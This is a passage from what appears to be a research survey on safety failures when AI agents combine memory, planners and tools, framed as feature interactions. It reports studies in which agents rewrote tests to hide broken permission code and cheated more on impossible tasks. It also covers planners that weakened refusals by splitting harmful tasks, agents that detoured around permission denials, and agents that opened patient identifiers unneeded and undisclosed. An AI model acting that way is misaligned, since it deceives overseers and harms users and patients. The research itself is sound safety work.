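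The user had asked only for fewer interruptions, but the notes also led the agents to skip checks that would not have interrupted the user. In another 100 tasks, nobody was available to ask, but the agent could run an optional check that would reveal the problem. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in at least 66% of runs and Opus 4.7 in at least 35%, though both almost always ran it without memory.

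### Notes that led agents to hide broken safeguards

Another experiment involved software tests, small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. In the earlier sessions, the code was correct and locked, but its test expected an older behavior, so the right repair was to update the test. After ten such repairs, Liang and colleagues gave the models 50 cases in which the test was correct and the locked code was broken. In one case, a permission check gave an unknown role the rights of an administrator. Each time, the agent should have left the test failing and reported the defect. The table shows how often it instead changed the test so that it passed despite the defect.

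| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

With notes, GPT-5.6 went from 36% to 96%. In 79% of the weakened tests from the Claude models, the agent rewrote the expected result to match the faulty one. This is worse than deleting the test, because an engineer who later fixes the code will see the test fail.

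These rates depend on very few notes, since each model produced only six sequences of repair sessions. Opus 4.8 hid the defect in 8% of runs after five repairs, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. More practice can hardly explain a rise followed by a fall, so the rate probably depends largely on how the model happened to word a particular note. Fable 5's rate is low partly because a safety classifier ended 39% of the sessions in which it had notes, and Liang and colleagues counted those as runs that hid nothing. Without them, the rate is 8.7%.

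The same notes increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by only 4 percentage points and Fable 5's by 1. Liang and colleagues conclude that the stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheat more with memory. But they counted runs that reached the message limit as honest, and memory changed how many runs reached it. Opus 4.7's cheating rate rose by 19 points across all runs but only from 88% to 95% among finished runs, so the overall increase comes largely from finishing more often.

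Memory also affected judgment. With notes from users who had asked for strict criticism, Opus 4.7 claimed flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with 1% without memory. Notes from users who had wanted kindness made the models more lenient, and all five Claude models more often preferred the user's poem to a better one.

### Errors in writing a memory and errors in acting on it

An agent can go wrong when it writes the note or when it uses it. Let H be the earlier conversation, m the memory kept from it, and sc the set of situations that each one covers. A writing error occurs when the memory covers situations that the conversation did not:

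sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

A user might say "go ahead, no need to check with me" about one deletion, and the agent might remember it as a rule against asking for confirmation. An acting error occurs when the agent applies an accurate memory m in a situation outside its scope, sc(m).

Transcripts help to tell these apart. A transcript can't be broader than the conversation it records, so any unwarranted action it causes must be an acting error. Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in 33% of runs with a transcript, so acting errors are common in that model even when the record is perfect. On tasks where the agent applied a batch of already reviewed decisions, transcripts did about as much damage as notes. In the test repairs, however, Sonnet 5 hid most defects when it had a note but almost none when it had a transcript.

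Errors in writing the notes don't seem to fully explain the rest. A model compared 599 notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of them as broader. But notes that it rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6's notes also caused harm, although only 15% of its permission notes contained a standing rule, compared with 69 to 94% for the Claude models. A short note at the start of a session may influence an agent more than the same words deep in a long transcript. If so, teaching models to write more careful notes would solve only part of the problem.

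Memory and caution meet the test for a feature interaction here. Memory should make later sessions follow the user's preferences, and caution should make the agent ask before a risky, irreversible action. Each works without the other. The two requirements are also compatible, because a preference about deleting scratch files doesn't conflict with asking about a payment.

Liang and colleagues chose later tasks that the notes did not fit, so their rates describe mismatched cases, which may be rare or common in ordinary use. The experiments also don't show whether a harmless note can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In the payment task, the user was entitled to ask for the payment run, and the agent's mistake was to skip the question.

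In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how agents with memory refuse tasks. They gave harmful tasks to teams of agents and varied how much of the team's record each agent could read. When every agent in a centrally directed team saw the whole record, the share of harmful browser tasks completed went from 35% to 45% for Llama 70B and from 3% to 1% for GPT-5.4. With 100 tasks in each condition, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The record also covered only the current task, so how notes from earlier sessions affect refusals remains unknown.

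### How splitting a task hides the reason to refuse

A planner can leave out the information that would give a model reason to refuse, as in the example of the man looking for his former partner. Sometimes the planner omits nothing and the harm comes only from combining steps, as when one step saves a confidential file to a shared folder and another publishes everything in that folder. A model that handles only one of these steps has no reason to refuse, even with complete instructions, so the refusal has to come from a component with information about both. People can also exploit this deliberately, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that refusals become much rarer when a harmful task arrives as a series of harmless-looking steps.

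Researchers have discussed this problem more than they have measured it. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* proposes ways to measure joint failures of well-behaved models but leaves the experiments to later work. Hagag and colleagues made one of the most systematic comparisons so far. They kept 100 harmful browser requests and the scoring rules fixed, and changed only how the agents were organized. In some arrangements, a planner gave a single executor either a general goal or detailed steps. In others, it directed specialist agents that each had only some of the browser's controls. The table shows the share of requests refused by either the planner or an executor.

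| Model | One agent | Planner, executor with a goal | Planner, executor with detailed steps | Planner, two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 94% | 93% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 94% | 72% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 97% | 99% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL | 83% | 57% | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 70B | 57% | 64% | 58% | 44% |

A planner doesn't always reduce refusals. GPT-4o refused more often with a planner and one executor than alone, though two specialists lowered the refusal rate in five of the six models. Hagag and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as robust because it completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement. But an agent can do damage without finishing a harmful task, and GPT-5.4 took at least one harmful action in 28% of runs when its planner wrote detailed steps, compared with 3% when it worked alone.

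Hagag and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to harmful intent being divided among the agents. That can't fully explain the drop for GPT-4o, because most of it came from the planner, which still received the entire request. The planner refused 40% of requests when it had two specialists to direct, whereas the single agent had refused 75% at the planning stage. Perhaps a model told to delegate work is less likely to check whether anyone should do it.

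The results were different for harmful programming tasks. GPT-4o refused during planning in 84% of runs with a single agent and 14% with three specialists, but the specialists then refused in another 39% of runs. A description of one part of a malicious program may reveal more about its purpose than an instruction to click a button. GPT-5.4 refused all 160 programming requests, regardless of how its planner divided the work.

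### What the planner's wording does

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, examined the effect of wording more directly. They wrote 300 computer tasks in which the user's instruction is harmless but the situation or the result is not. In one, the user asks the agent to deal with an email that turns out to be a phishing attempt with a malicious script attached. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone, did something harmful in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks. When GPT-5 planned and Sonnet operated the computer, this rose to 92.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the pair could take up to 25 actions and Sonnet alone only 15.

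A smaller experiment avoids that problem. Ding and colleagues picked 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused at the first step in all three runs alone but had never refused under the planner. They then gave Sonnet, again working alone, one of three instructions:

- With the user's original instruction, 27.9% of the tasks ended in harm.
- With the planner's subtasks joined into one list, the figure was 79.1%.
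- With an instruction that the model had reconstructed from that list, it was 86.1%.

Sonnet saw all the subtasks at once in this experiment, so the planner's wording was enough to weaken its refusals. The reconstruction also did not restore whatever had alerted Sonnet in the original instruction. This fits the analogy with Bob's call forwarding, which predicts that a model will refuse more often when it sees the original request. A full test would show Sonnet the original instruction and the subtasks together. The gap is probably larger than it would be for typical tasks, because Ding and colleagues selected tasks on which the pair had failed every time.

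When Sonnet did refuse, it almost always did so at the first step. In the pair, nearly all refusals came from the planner. On a sample of 80 tasks, the planner refused 5 when each subtask could take at most two actions and 15 when it had to describe the whole job in a single subtask. Writing "log in to the bank and transfer funds" makes the risk more obvious than writing "type username".

Refusals can also depend on details that seem too ordinary to mention. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) tested a planner for agents that act in physical surroundings and found that adding one everyday object turned 20.2% of its refusals into unsafe plans. The planner often stopped refusing when the instruction was dangerous only in that particular scene.

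### Pairs of models

In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 harmful requests to four small models, first directly and then through a planner. Claude Haiku 4.5 planned for the other three models, and GPT-4o-mini planned for Claude.

| Model that carries out the task | Complied when asked directly | Complied through a planner |
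|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 1% |

Gemini was the safest of the four models when asked directly but the second least safe with a planner. Part of the change may come from one sentence in the harness, which described the task to the executor as "validated and approved" by the planner. In a related version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues instead told the executor to evaluate the task independently, and GPT-4o-mini's compliance fell from 60% to 13%.

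Liu and colleagues also looked at why GPT-4o-mini became safer. Claude, as its planner, refused about 47% of the requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 6.3% of the requests Claude refused and 78.6% of those for which Claude produced steps. They conclude that the planner protects by refusing and does not make the remaining tasks safer. The 78.6% probably overstates the danger of the steps themselves, because the requests Claude agreed to plan were presumably the ones that looked least harmful.

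The numbers are rough because they depended heavily on which model judged the answers. The executors had no tools and could only write, so another model had to decide whether they had complied. On a sample of GPT-4o-mini's answers, one judge found compliance in 48% and another in 20%.

### When a refusal looks like a missed call

In another of Zave's telephone examples, a subscriber has both call blocking and voice mail. When a blocked person calls, call blocking sends back a ringing tone but doesn't ring any phone. Voice mail treats this as an unanswered call and takes a message, so the subscriber gets a message from someone they had blocked. Both features do what they should, but voice mail can't distinguish a call the subscriber refused from one they missed.

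A planner could make the same mistake with a refusal. In *CLIMATEAGENT* (2025), a system for analyzing climate data, the harness reruns a subtask, up to a set limit, whenever an agent reports an error. The planner in *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (2026) works with a coordinating agent that can hand a task to a different agent when the first one cannot complete it. Both methods make sense for a failed download, but if the harness also records a refusal as an error, each retry gives the model another chance to comply. A model that refuses a request 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, refuses three times in a row only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. Real attempts are probably not fully independent, so the loss would be smaller. Handing the task to another model could be worse, because the task may reach one that complies.

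None of these studies directly observed a planner working around another model's refusal in this way. In the programming tasks of Hagag and colleagues, many runs ended with a specialist's refusal that GPT-4o's planner did not get around. The researchers don't report how often a planner got the harmful work done by other means after a refusal.

There is better evidence that agents continue after software denies them something. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents that hit a blocked network connection averaged 10.5 denied operations per trial. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly distinguish a denial from a technical fault, but often get around the denial when an error message suggests another way to continue.

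Newer models don't necessarily give up more readily. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested models with a search tool that reported finding nothing reliable. Two Qwen3 models then responded that they didn't know in 97% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 57%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in only about 3%. The questions were harmless, and the two newer Claude models could often answer correctly anyway, so working around the tool was sometimes right. A planner has to recognize when a workaround is wrong, and it can't if the harness reports refusals and faults in the same way.

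## What must a specification of a refusal say?

The φ1 and φ2 test needs a property for each feature, but researchers have not agreed on one for refusal. Some count a sentence declining the request as a refusal and others count the absence of a tool call, so the same run can pass by one measure and fail by the other. Researchers need to specify what a refusal is supposed to achieve before they can say that a planner or a memory broke it.

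### Parts that come without specifications

Kästner and colleagues trace the difficulty to the reason developers use machine learning. Developers train a model when they can't write rules for a task, so they have no rules against which to check its output. Their main example is a system that captions photographs using three learned models. One detects objects, another composes 500 plausible sentences about them, and the last picks the sentence that fits the picture best. Given a photograph of a cake made of diapers, the system wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had treated a sitting blender as plausible, and the ranking model had picked the sentence despite the doubtful word. Each model contributed to the mistake, but none broke a rule, so an engineer can't say which one to repair.

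In tax software, each part computes a figure that is right or wrong for its input, so an engineer can find the part that caused an error, and fixing it shouldn't make the system less correct. But repairing one part of the caption system can make its captions worse. When researchers replaced the detector's output for a picture of a teddy bear with a perfect list of objects, the new caption included a person who wasn't there.

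A refusal rate has the same weakness. If a model refused 97% of a set of harmful requests, the developer of a planner still doesn't know which 3% it didn't refuse, or what the planner must leave unchanged for the rate to hold.

Kästner and colleagues don't conclude that people should stop combining learned parts. Most ordinary software also has only informal, partial documentation, and engineers combine it anyway. The paper describes two WordPress plugins. One replaces "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather code. Specifying either plugin more carefully would hardly have helped. If each required an untouched blog post, nobody could use both, and if each allowed for any earlier change, its author could promise nothing about the user's text.

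Feature interaction research developed methods for this situation. Engineers inspect pairs of features for overlapping conditions or shared resources, write tests that a feature must pass whatever else is installed, and design systems that keep features apart or settle conflicts by a fixed rule. When the parts are learned, Kästner and colleagues expect more from design than from specifications, because even weak specifications are hard to write for them. But a designer still has to know what to protect, and a partial specification can supply that.

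### When the features do not settle the answer

In Zave's example of double forwarding, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. A call to Alice should reach Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary, but not if Alice has only borrowed Bob's office. The exchange has the same data in both situations, namely two forwarding entries and a caller who dialed Alice. Any rule based only on these data gives the same result both times, so it is wrong in one of them, however precisely it is worded. The data don't include why each person forwards calls. If Bob could choose between forwarding every call that reaches his phone and forwarding only calls dialed to him, the exchange could handle both situations. Zave defines the correct behavior in such cases as the behavior that people want, which the features' descriptions don't contain.

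Requests to a model can have the same gap. "Show me Maria Keller's test results" may come from the doctor treating her or from a neighbor who works in the hospital's billing office. The words, tools and record are the same in both cases. A specification therefore has to mention who is asking and for what purpose, and some part of the system has to supply that information.

### Three versions of one refusal

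Suppose a hospital has an agent that answers questions from staff and patients. It can open patient records, send messages and save files, and it keeps notes between sessions. The developers want it to refuse to disclose records to people who have no right to see them.

The simplest specification is that the reply declines whenever an unauthorized person asks for a record. This may be enough for a chatbot, but a reply reveals little about what an agent has done. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested five models on clinical questions that they could answer without knowing who the patient was. The models also had a tool that returned direct identifiers, and the 100 synthetic records contained unique strings planted to trace anything taken from them. Claude Opus 4.8 never used the tool for these questions, and GPT-5.5 used it only under the weaker privacy policies.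 The other three models used it even under the strictest policy. In 48 to 93% of those cases, depending on the model, the final answer contained none of the planted strings, so a reviewer who read only the answers would not have noticed the access.

A refusal in words can also depend on who the model is told will read its reply. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, gave four older models requests for personal data and changed the sentence that described the recipient. GPT-4o disclosed protected data in 83% of cases when the recipient was a person using a secure portal and 96% when it was an automated agent. Both rates are high because the researchers wrote the requests to provoke leaks. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o also disclosed more to a human engineer in a data workflow, so the technical setting may matter more than whether the recipient is an AI.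 The same check on Llama 3.3 70B found no clear effect. For GPT-4o at least, tests with human recipients would have underestimated how often the model discloses protected data to another agent.

The next version is "no forbidden call is made", meaning that the agent never opens a record on behalf of an unauthorized person. Software can check this from a log of tool calls without interpreting any prose. This specification fails when the agent already has the information. Suppose a doctor discusses a patient's diagnosis with the agent in the morning, and the agent keeps a note. In the afternoon a receptionist asks for a reminder letter to the same patient, and the agent mentions the diagnosis in the draft without opening a record.

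Permitted calls can also together leak information. The agent may properly open a record to write a discharge letter, then save the letter in a folder that copies its contents to an outside contractor. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes permission to read information from permission to pass it to another tool. Some harm involves no suspicious tool call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applied rules about tool calls to recordings of attacks on agents. Of the attacks that the rules missed, 82% included no malicious call. In some of these, the agent did what the attacker wanted through its written reply.

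The third version is "no record reaches an unauthorized person by any path". It restricts where information ends up, regardless of how many steps and parts are involved. A developer can make it precise using contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as information flowing in ways appropriate to the setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) explains that the theory describes a flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the conditions for sharing it. For example, the agent may send Maria Keller's test results to her doctor for treatment, but sending them to the neighbor in billing would be inappropriate, even if everything else about the flow were the same. Computer scientists have written privacy rules from legislation in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, so such a property can be exact enough to check.

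"Any path" covers many routes in an agent. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists places where copies of patient data can persist after someone deletes the original, including summaries, cached prompts, messages between agents and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text for searching). None of the clinical benchmarks it covers measures whether a deletion reaches all these places.

The agent may also work out something that no stored item contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 288 synthetic histories. In a typical history, one session includes the date of an appointment, another includes a booking code, and a third shows that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. An agent needs all three to infer that the user is attending the program on that date. The researchers gave a nine-billion-parameter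 model an ordinary task that didn't require the secret, and told it not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. The model stated the complete secret in 6 to 14% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, and in 23% when it was given the full history.

The table shows which leaks violate each version. A leak that violates none of them would pass every test based on them.

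| Leak | Violates "the model says no"? | Violates "no forbidden call"? | Violates "no path"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines in writing but opens the record and sends it to the person asking | No | Yes | Yes |
| A note from an earlier session puts a diagnosis into a receptionist's letter | No | No | Yes |
| The agent saves a discharge letter in a folder that a contractor can read | No | No | Yes |
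| The agent infers a diagnosis from harmless notes and mentions it to a colleague of the patient | No | No | Only if "record" includes what someone can infer from it |

Even the last version permits the unnecessary access that Lee and colleagues measured, as long as no unauthorized person ever receives the identifiers. A hospital that wants its agent to open only what a task requires needs a separate rule. The hospital also has to decide whether an outside company that runs the model counts as a recipient.

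### What the refusal takes for granted

No model can keep a record from every unauthorized person by itself. The property depends on at least three assumptions about the rest of the system:

- Every item in memory, including summaries, carries accurate information about who may see it.
- Every tool has a correct label saying what it can do and where it sends data.
- The harness knows who is asking, and gets this from a source that the person can't change by typing a message.

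Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, turns the memory assumption into a rule. The harness stores each item with its audience, the people who were present when the agent learned it. If V is the set of people in the current conversation and Aud(m) is the audience of item m, then m may enter the model's context only if

V ⊆ Aud(m)

Suppose the agent learns a test result in a conversation with a doctor and a nurse. It can later use the result with the nurse alone, but not if a receptionist joins. If the harness can't identify who is present, it supplies only public information. The rule excluded every forbidden item in 79 synthetic scenarios, though Liu points out that this follows from the rule itself and doesn't measure resistance to real attacks.

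The rule still depends on the messaging system to name the participants correctly. Also, a summary that blends several conversations no longer shows where each fact came from. Liu's system withholds some of these summaries from everyone except the agent's owner. In a hospital, the rule would also be too strict at a change of shift. The doctor taking over was not in the earlier conversation but may be entitled to the result, so a hospital would need to consider current roles as well as past attendance when deciding who can see it.

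A sentence in the chat can break the assumption about who is asking. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of pressing a model to open identifiers it didn't need, and the most effective was to claim that someone had already approved the workflow. Under the three stricter privacy policies, the models that used the identifier tool unnecessarily did so in 43 to 76% of runs with this claim, compared with about 1% or less when the user only asked the clinical question. If the specification uses the word "authorized" without defining who decides, the model may accept the user's word for it.

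### Requests that the agent must grant

An agent that refuses everything satisfies all three versions, but it is useless, and in a hospital it could be dangerous. The specification must therefore also require the agent to provide a record when an authorized person needs it for a permitted purpose, such as when patients ask for their own results or doctors are treating them. Emergencies probably need their own rule. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) warns that delayed access can endanger a patient, but also calls for limits on what can be opened in an emergency and for accountability afterward. A developer might let an emergency doctor open the record at once and require a review the next day.

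Claude Opus 4.8's results show why both halves matter. It was perfect on the questions that didn't require identifiers, but on tasks that did, it omitted 15.4% of the necessary calls under one of the stricter policies. A test for leaks alone would not detect those omissions.

The loss of permitted work can be much larger. Xiao and colleagues tested an agent on customer service tasks that its operating rules either permitted or forbade. Without the rules, it completed 91% of the permitted tasks and correctly blocked 32% of the forbidden ones. Adding the rules to the prompt raised correct blocking to 94% but lowered completion to 64%. When a second model judged every call, correct blocking was 98% and completion was 24%.

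A single score can combine the two halves. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey, use the safe success rate. For a set of tasks T and a safety property φ,

SSR = |{t ∈ T : the agent completes t correctly and its run satisfies φ}| / |T|

If agents are scored on completing tasks safely and correctly, refusing a request they ought to refuse must count as correct. Otherwise, the score would penalize the right behavior. The survey describes one study in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single result, and the survey calls for replication.

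### From losses to rules

Developers who think of leaks one at a time, as in the hospital example, will miss some. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more systematic method, widely used in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. Analysts use it to look for harm that arises from how parts interact, even when no part has failed.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents, using a calendar assistant as the example. The assistant resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, which list events, update an event and send email. A user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting with Bob, so the assistant offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. With no attacker involved and every tool working, the assistant then mentions the appointment in its email to Bob.

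The analysis goes through these steps:

1. List the people whom the assistant affects, here the user and the other attendees.
2. Ask what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the attendees value timely news of changes.
3. Turn each value into a loss, such as a leak of private information or a late notice.
4. Find behavior that could cause the loss, such as putting private details in an email.
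5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.

The calendar assistant has two requirements. Its emails about a change must include only essential details of the event, leaving out private reasons unless the user authorizes them, and it must promptly tell the other attendees about every change. The same steps would give the hospital system both a limit on sharing information and a duty to share it, since a patient can be harmed by a leak or by a doctor who couldn't see an allergy in time.

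Software can't check whether a reason is private or whether an email is prompt, so Doshi and colleagues refine each requirement into a rule about data or tool calls. The data-flow rule makes the details of each event private to its attendees. Anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information that its recipient isn't allowed to know. Bob attends the work meeting but not the medical appointment, so he may learn the meeting's new time but not the reason for it. The ordering rule requires the assistant to follow each update directly with one email to every attendee.

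These rules can interact. The model has read the whole calendar by the time it writes to Bob, so on the strictest reading everything it writes derives from the appointment. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that forbids sending email after listing events. An assistant under that policy can't notify anyone once it has looked at the calendar, and it breaks the ordering rule whenever it moves a meeting. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which would let it follow both rules.

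An agent can also follow the rules and still not meet the requirement behind them. An empty email to every attendee satisfies both rules but tells nobody that the meeting has moved. Having a language model translate requirements into rules makes such gaps more likely. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which models preserved the meaning of only 25 to 34% of the descriptions they translated into a formal planning language.

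Enforcing the data-flow rule requires knowing which information is private and which tools send data out. Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, which has only optional hints about this. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far its output can be trusted. If a label were "unsure", the harness would ask the user. A company can probably rely on the labels of tools it built itself, but on an open market a label is only an unverified claim by the tool's maker. Doshi and colleagues propose restricting companies to trusted vendors or having labels certified. With correct labels, an automated check of a small formal model found no way for the calendar assistant to leak private data.

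They chose an agent with one narrow job because they doubt that anyone can state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. Refusals in general-purpose models have to cover weapons, fraud, stalking and much else, so a complete specification is probably infeasible. It is more realistic to specify one kind of refusal in one deployment, like the hospital's.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

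The hospital's assumptions and its property belong together, and engineers have a standard form for such pairs. An assume-guarantee contract consists of an assumption A about a part's surroundings and a guarantee G about the part itself. A part M satisfies the contract if every run it can produce either satisfies G or violates A:

runs(M) ⊆ G ∪ not-A

Xiao and colleagues use refunds as an example of a contract. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about authorized amounts, and the guarantee is that the agent never refunds more than the authorized amount. If the service wrongly authorizes $500 and the agent refunds $500, the assumption has failed, but the agent has kept its contract. If the service authorizes $42 and the agent refunds $50, the agent is at fault. Such a contract makes it easier to assign blame than it was in the caption system.

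Contracts also allow reasoning from parts to the whole, as long as the guarantee of one part establishes the assumption of the next. The hospital could write two:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The login system correctly identifies everyone in the conversation | The model receives only notes that everyone present may see, including all the notes it needs for the request |
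| Model and tools | The model receives only such notes, and tool labels are correct | Records go only to authorized people, and authorized people get the records they need |

If the login system and the labels are correct and both parts keep their contracts, no record reaches an unauthorized person from memory or through the tools. If a leak occurs, the developers can check these four conditions one by one.

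Few existing agents come close to this. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where the program calls a model and acts on its reply. AI agents inferred what each place should check from a description of its job, without seeing the code, and separately extracted what the code did check. Human reviewers checked each step. The code failed to meet 63% of the expected constraints, and only 5.3% of the places met all of theirs. These figures depend on how demanding the expected constraints were. A less subjective finding is that no code verified 67% of the constraints in prompts, so these were only requests to the model. "Do not open records for visitors" would be one of these. The program could instead check each call, or leave out the record tool when the user is a visitor.

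### Contracts that hold most of the time

No one can guarantee that a language model will satisfy a contract in every run. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, therefore attach a probability to each guarantee. Suppose the memory and the model each keep their guarantee in 99% of runs. Let F1 and F2 be the events that the first and the second part fail. Then

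Pr(F1 or F2) ≤ Pr(F1) + Pr(F2) = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02

so both guarantees hold in at least 98% of runs. In general, for two parts with probabilities p1 and p2,

Pr(both hold) ≥ max(0, p1 + p2 − 1)

The bound doesn't require the failures to be independent, which is useful because the parts of an agent often share one model. The worst case of 98% occurs when the two parts never fail in the same run. Both parts succeed in 98.01% of runs if their failures are independent, and in 99% if they always fail together.

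Shared failures are harmless here only because the system needs both parts to work. They matter a lot when one part backs up another. Suppose either of two checks can stop a leak, and each misses 1% of leaks. If their failures are independent, the checks together miss 0.01%. But two checks that use the same model might miss the same leaks, in which case they would together still miss 1%.

With more parts, or more steps that all have to go right, the guaranteed minimum falls quickly.

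| Parts or steps, each 99% reliable | Guaranteed minimum | If failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% |

At 100 steps the bound is uninformative because it is true of every system. The same happens with two parts that each hold half the time. Even 98% may be a poor result, since an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could fail on 200 of them.

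A more serious limit is that both rates have to describe the parts as they behave in the combined system. Suppose the memory works correctly 99% of the time, and the model withholds records in 99% of chat tests but only 60% of the time once it has memory and tools. The correct lower bound is then 0.99 + 0.60 − 1, or 59%. Gupta and colleagues found similar gaps between refusal rates in chat and behavior with tools, so a developer can't take the model's rate from a chat benchmark. A better method is to test the model on the real memory's output in cases where the memory worked correctly. Multiplying the model's rate in those tests by the memory's rate gives the exact probability that both work, again without assuming independence.

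These rates are also averages over some mix of requests. The failures may all come from one wording, and anyone who finds it can use it every time. Bensalem and colleagues add that developers must measure again after every model update. They also note that standard statistical methods assume independent samples, while each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps.

A classical contract also guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. If a summary in memory has lost the label on one fact, the model's contract no longer covers that run, although the model may still behave well. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts in which a small violation weakens the guarantee only a little. That requires a way to measure how much two behaviors differ. Engineers can measure differences in speed and distance, but not yet in the meaning of text.

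## Can interactions be found by analysis before the system runs?

Engineers can search for feature interactions by analyzing a description of a system instead of running it. The description may be a set of logical formulas or a simplified model of how the system moves between states. Researchers call these techniques formal methods and wrote more about them than about any other approach to telephone features. Calder and colleagues counted roughly four publications on formal methods for every two on software engineering techniques and one on methods that work during a call. Formal methods are attractive because an analysis can in principle cover every sequence of events that the description allows, while a test follows only one.

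### Three ways to look for a conflict

Calder and colleagues group formal methods by whether the engineer specifies properties, behavior, or both. The screening case shows how these methods differ. Subscriber A has C on a list of blocked numbers, and B forwards calls to C when busy.

Methods that use only properties start from a logical statement of what each feature should achieve, and software searches the statements for a contradiction:

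φ1: if a caller finds B busy and C free, the caller gets through to C

φ2: A never gets through to C

These two statements are consistent on their own, since both are true if A never calls B. They contradict each other once the engineer adds that A calls B while B is busy and C is free. This approach needs no model of the exchange, but someone has to know that this situation can arise.

Methods that use only behavior start from a description of how each feature operates, usually as states and the transitions between them. Software combines the descriptions and looks for general signs of trouble. One sign is deadlock, a state the system can't leave. Another is a loop, as when A forwards to B and B forwards to A. A third is nondeterminism, in which the same event allows two next steps, as when call waiting and forwarding on busy both respond to a second call. Calder and colleagues suggest this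 approach may be better at finding interactions nobody predicted, because the engineer doesn't have to say in advance what could go wrong.

But it would probably miss the screening case, because the exchange checks the number, forwards the call and connects it without getting stuck or having to choose between two steps. Only someone who knows what screening is for can tell that the screening failed.

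Methods that use both properties and behavior apply the φ1 and φ2 test directly. The engineer builds a model of the combined features, and software checks it against the combined properties. The most thorough version is model checking, in which a program explores every state the model can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that led there, called a trace or counterexample.

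*Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (Au and Atlee, 1997) provides some evidence on how many interactions can be found by looking for general signs. Au and Atlee described telephone features as state machines and tried their tools on 23 known interactions listed by Bellcore, a telephone research company. The tools looked for four signs: one feature diverting another, one feature changing another's data, two features competing for scarce equipment, and states that a feature could no longer reach. They found 11 of the 23 interactions. Finding another four required a check of explicit assertions, and Au and Atlee had not finished building that check.

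All four of those involved outgoing call screening, although the general signs did reveal one other interaction with that feature. This makes sense, because when a feature meant to prevent something fails, it may leave no trace, and the call goes through as usual. Refusals are also meant to prevent something, so an agent that carries out a harmful request may look as if it is working normally.

### A model of screening and forwarding

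A model checker needs much less detail than a real exchange contains. The model below has seven states and covers only calls that A makes to B or C.

| State | Next state in the base service | Change made by a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Checking B or checking C, depending on whom A dials | None |
| Checking B | Routing to B | None |
| Checking C | Routing to C | Screening: idle |
| Routing to B | Talking to B if B is free, idle if B is busy | Forwarding: routing to C if B is busy |
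| Routing to C | Talking to C if C is free, idle if C is busy | None |
| Talking to B | Idle | None |
| Talking to C | Idle | None |

In temporal logic, φ2 becomes

G ¬(A is talking to C)

where G means "at every point in the run" and ¬ means "not".
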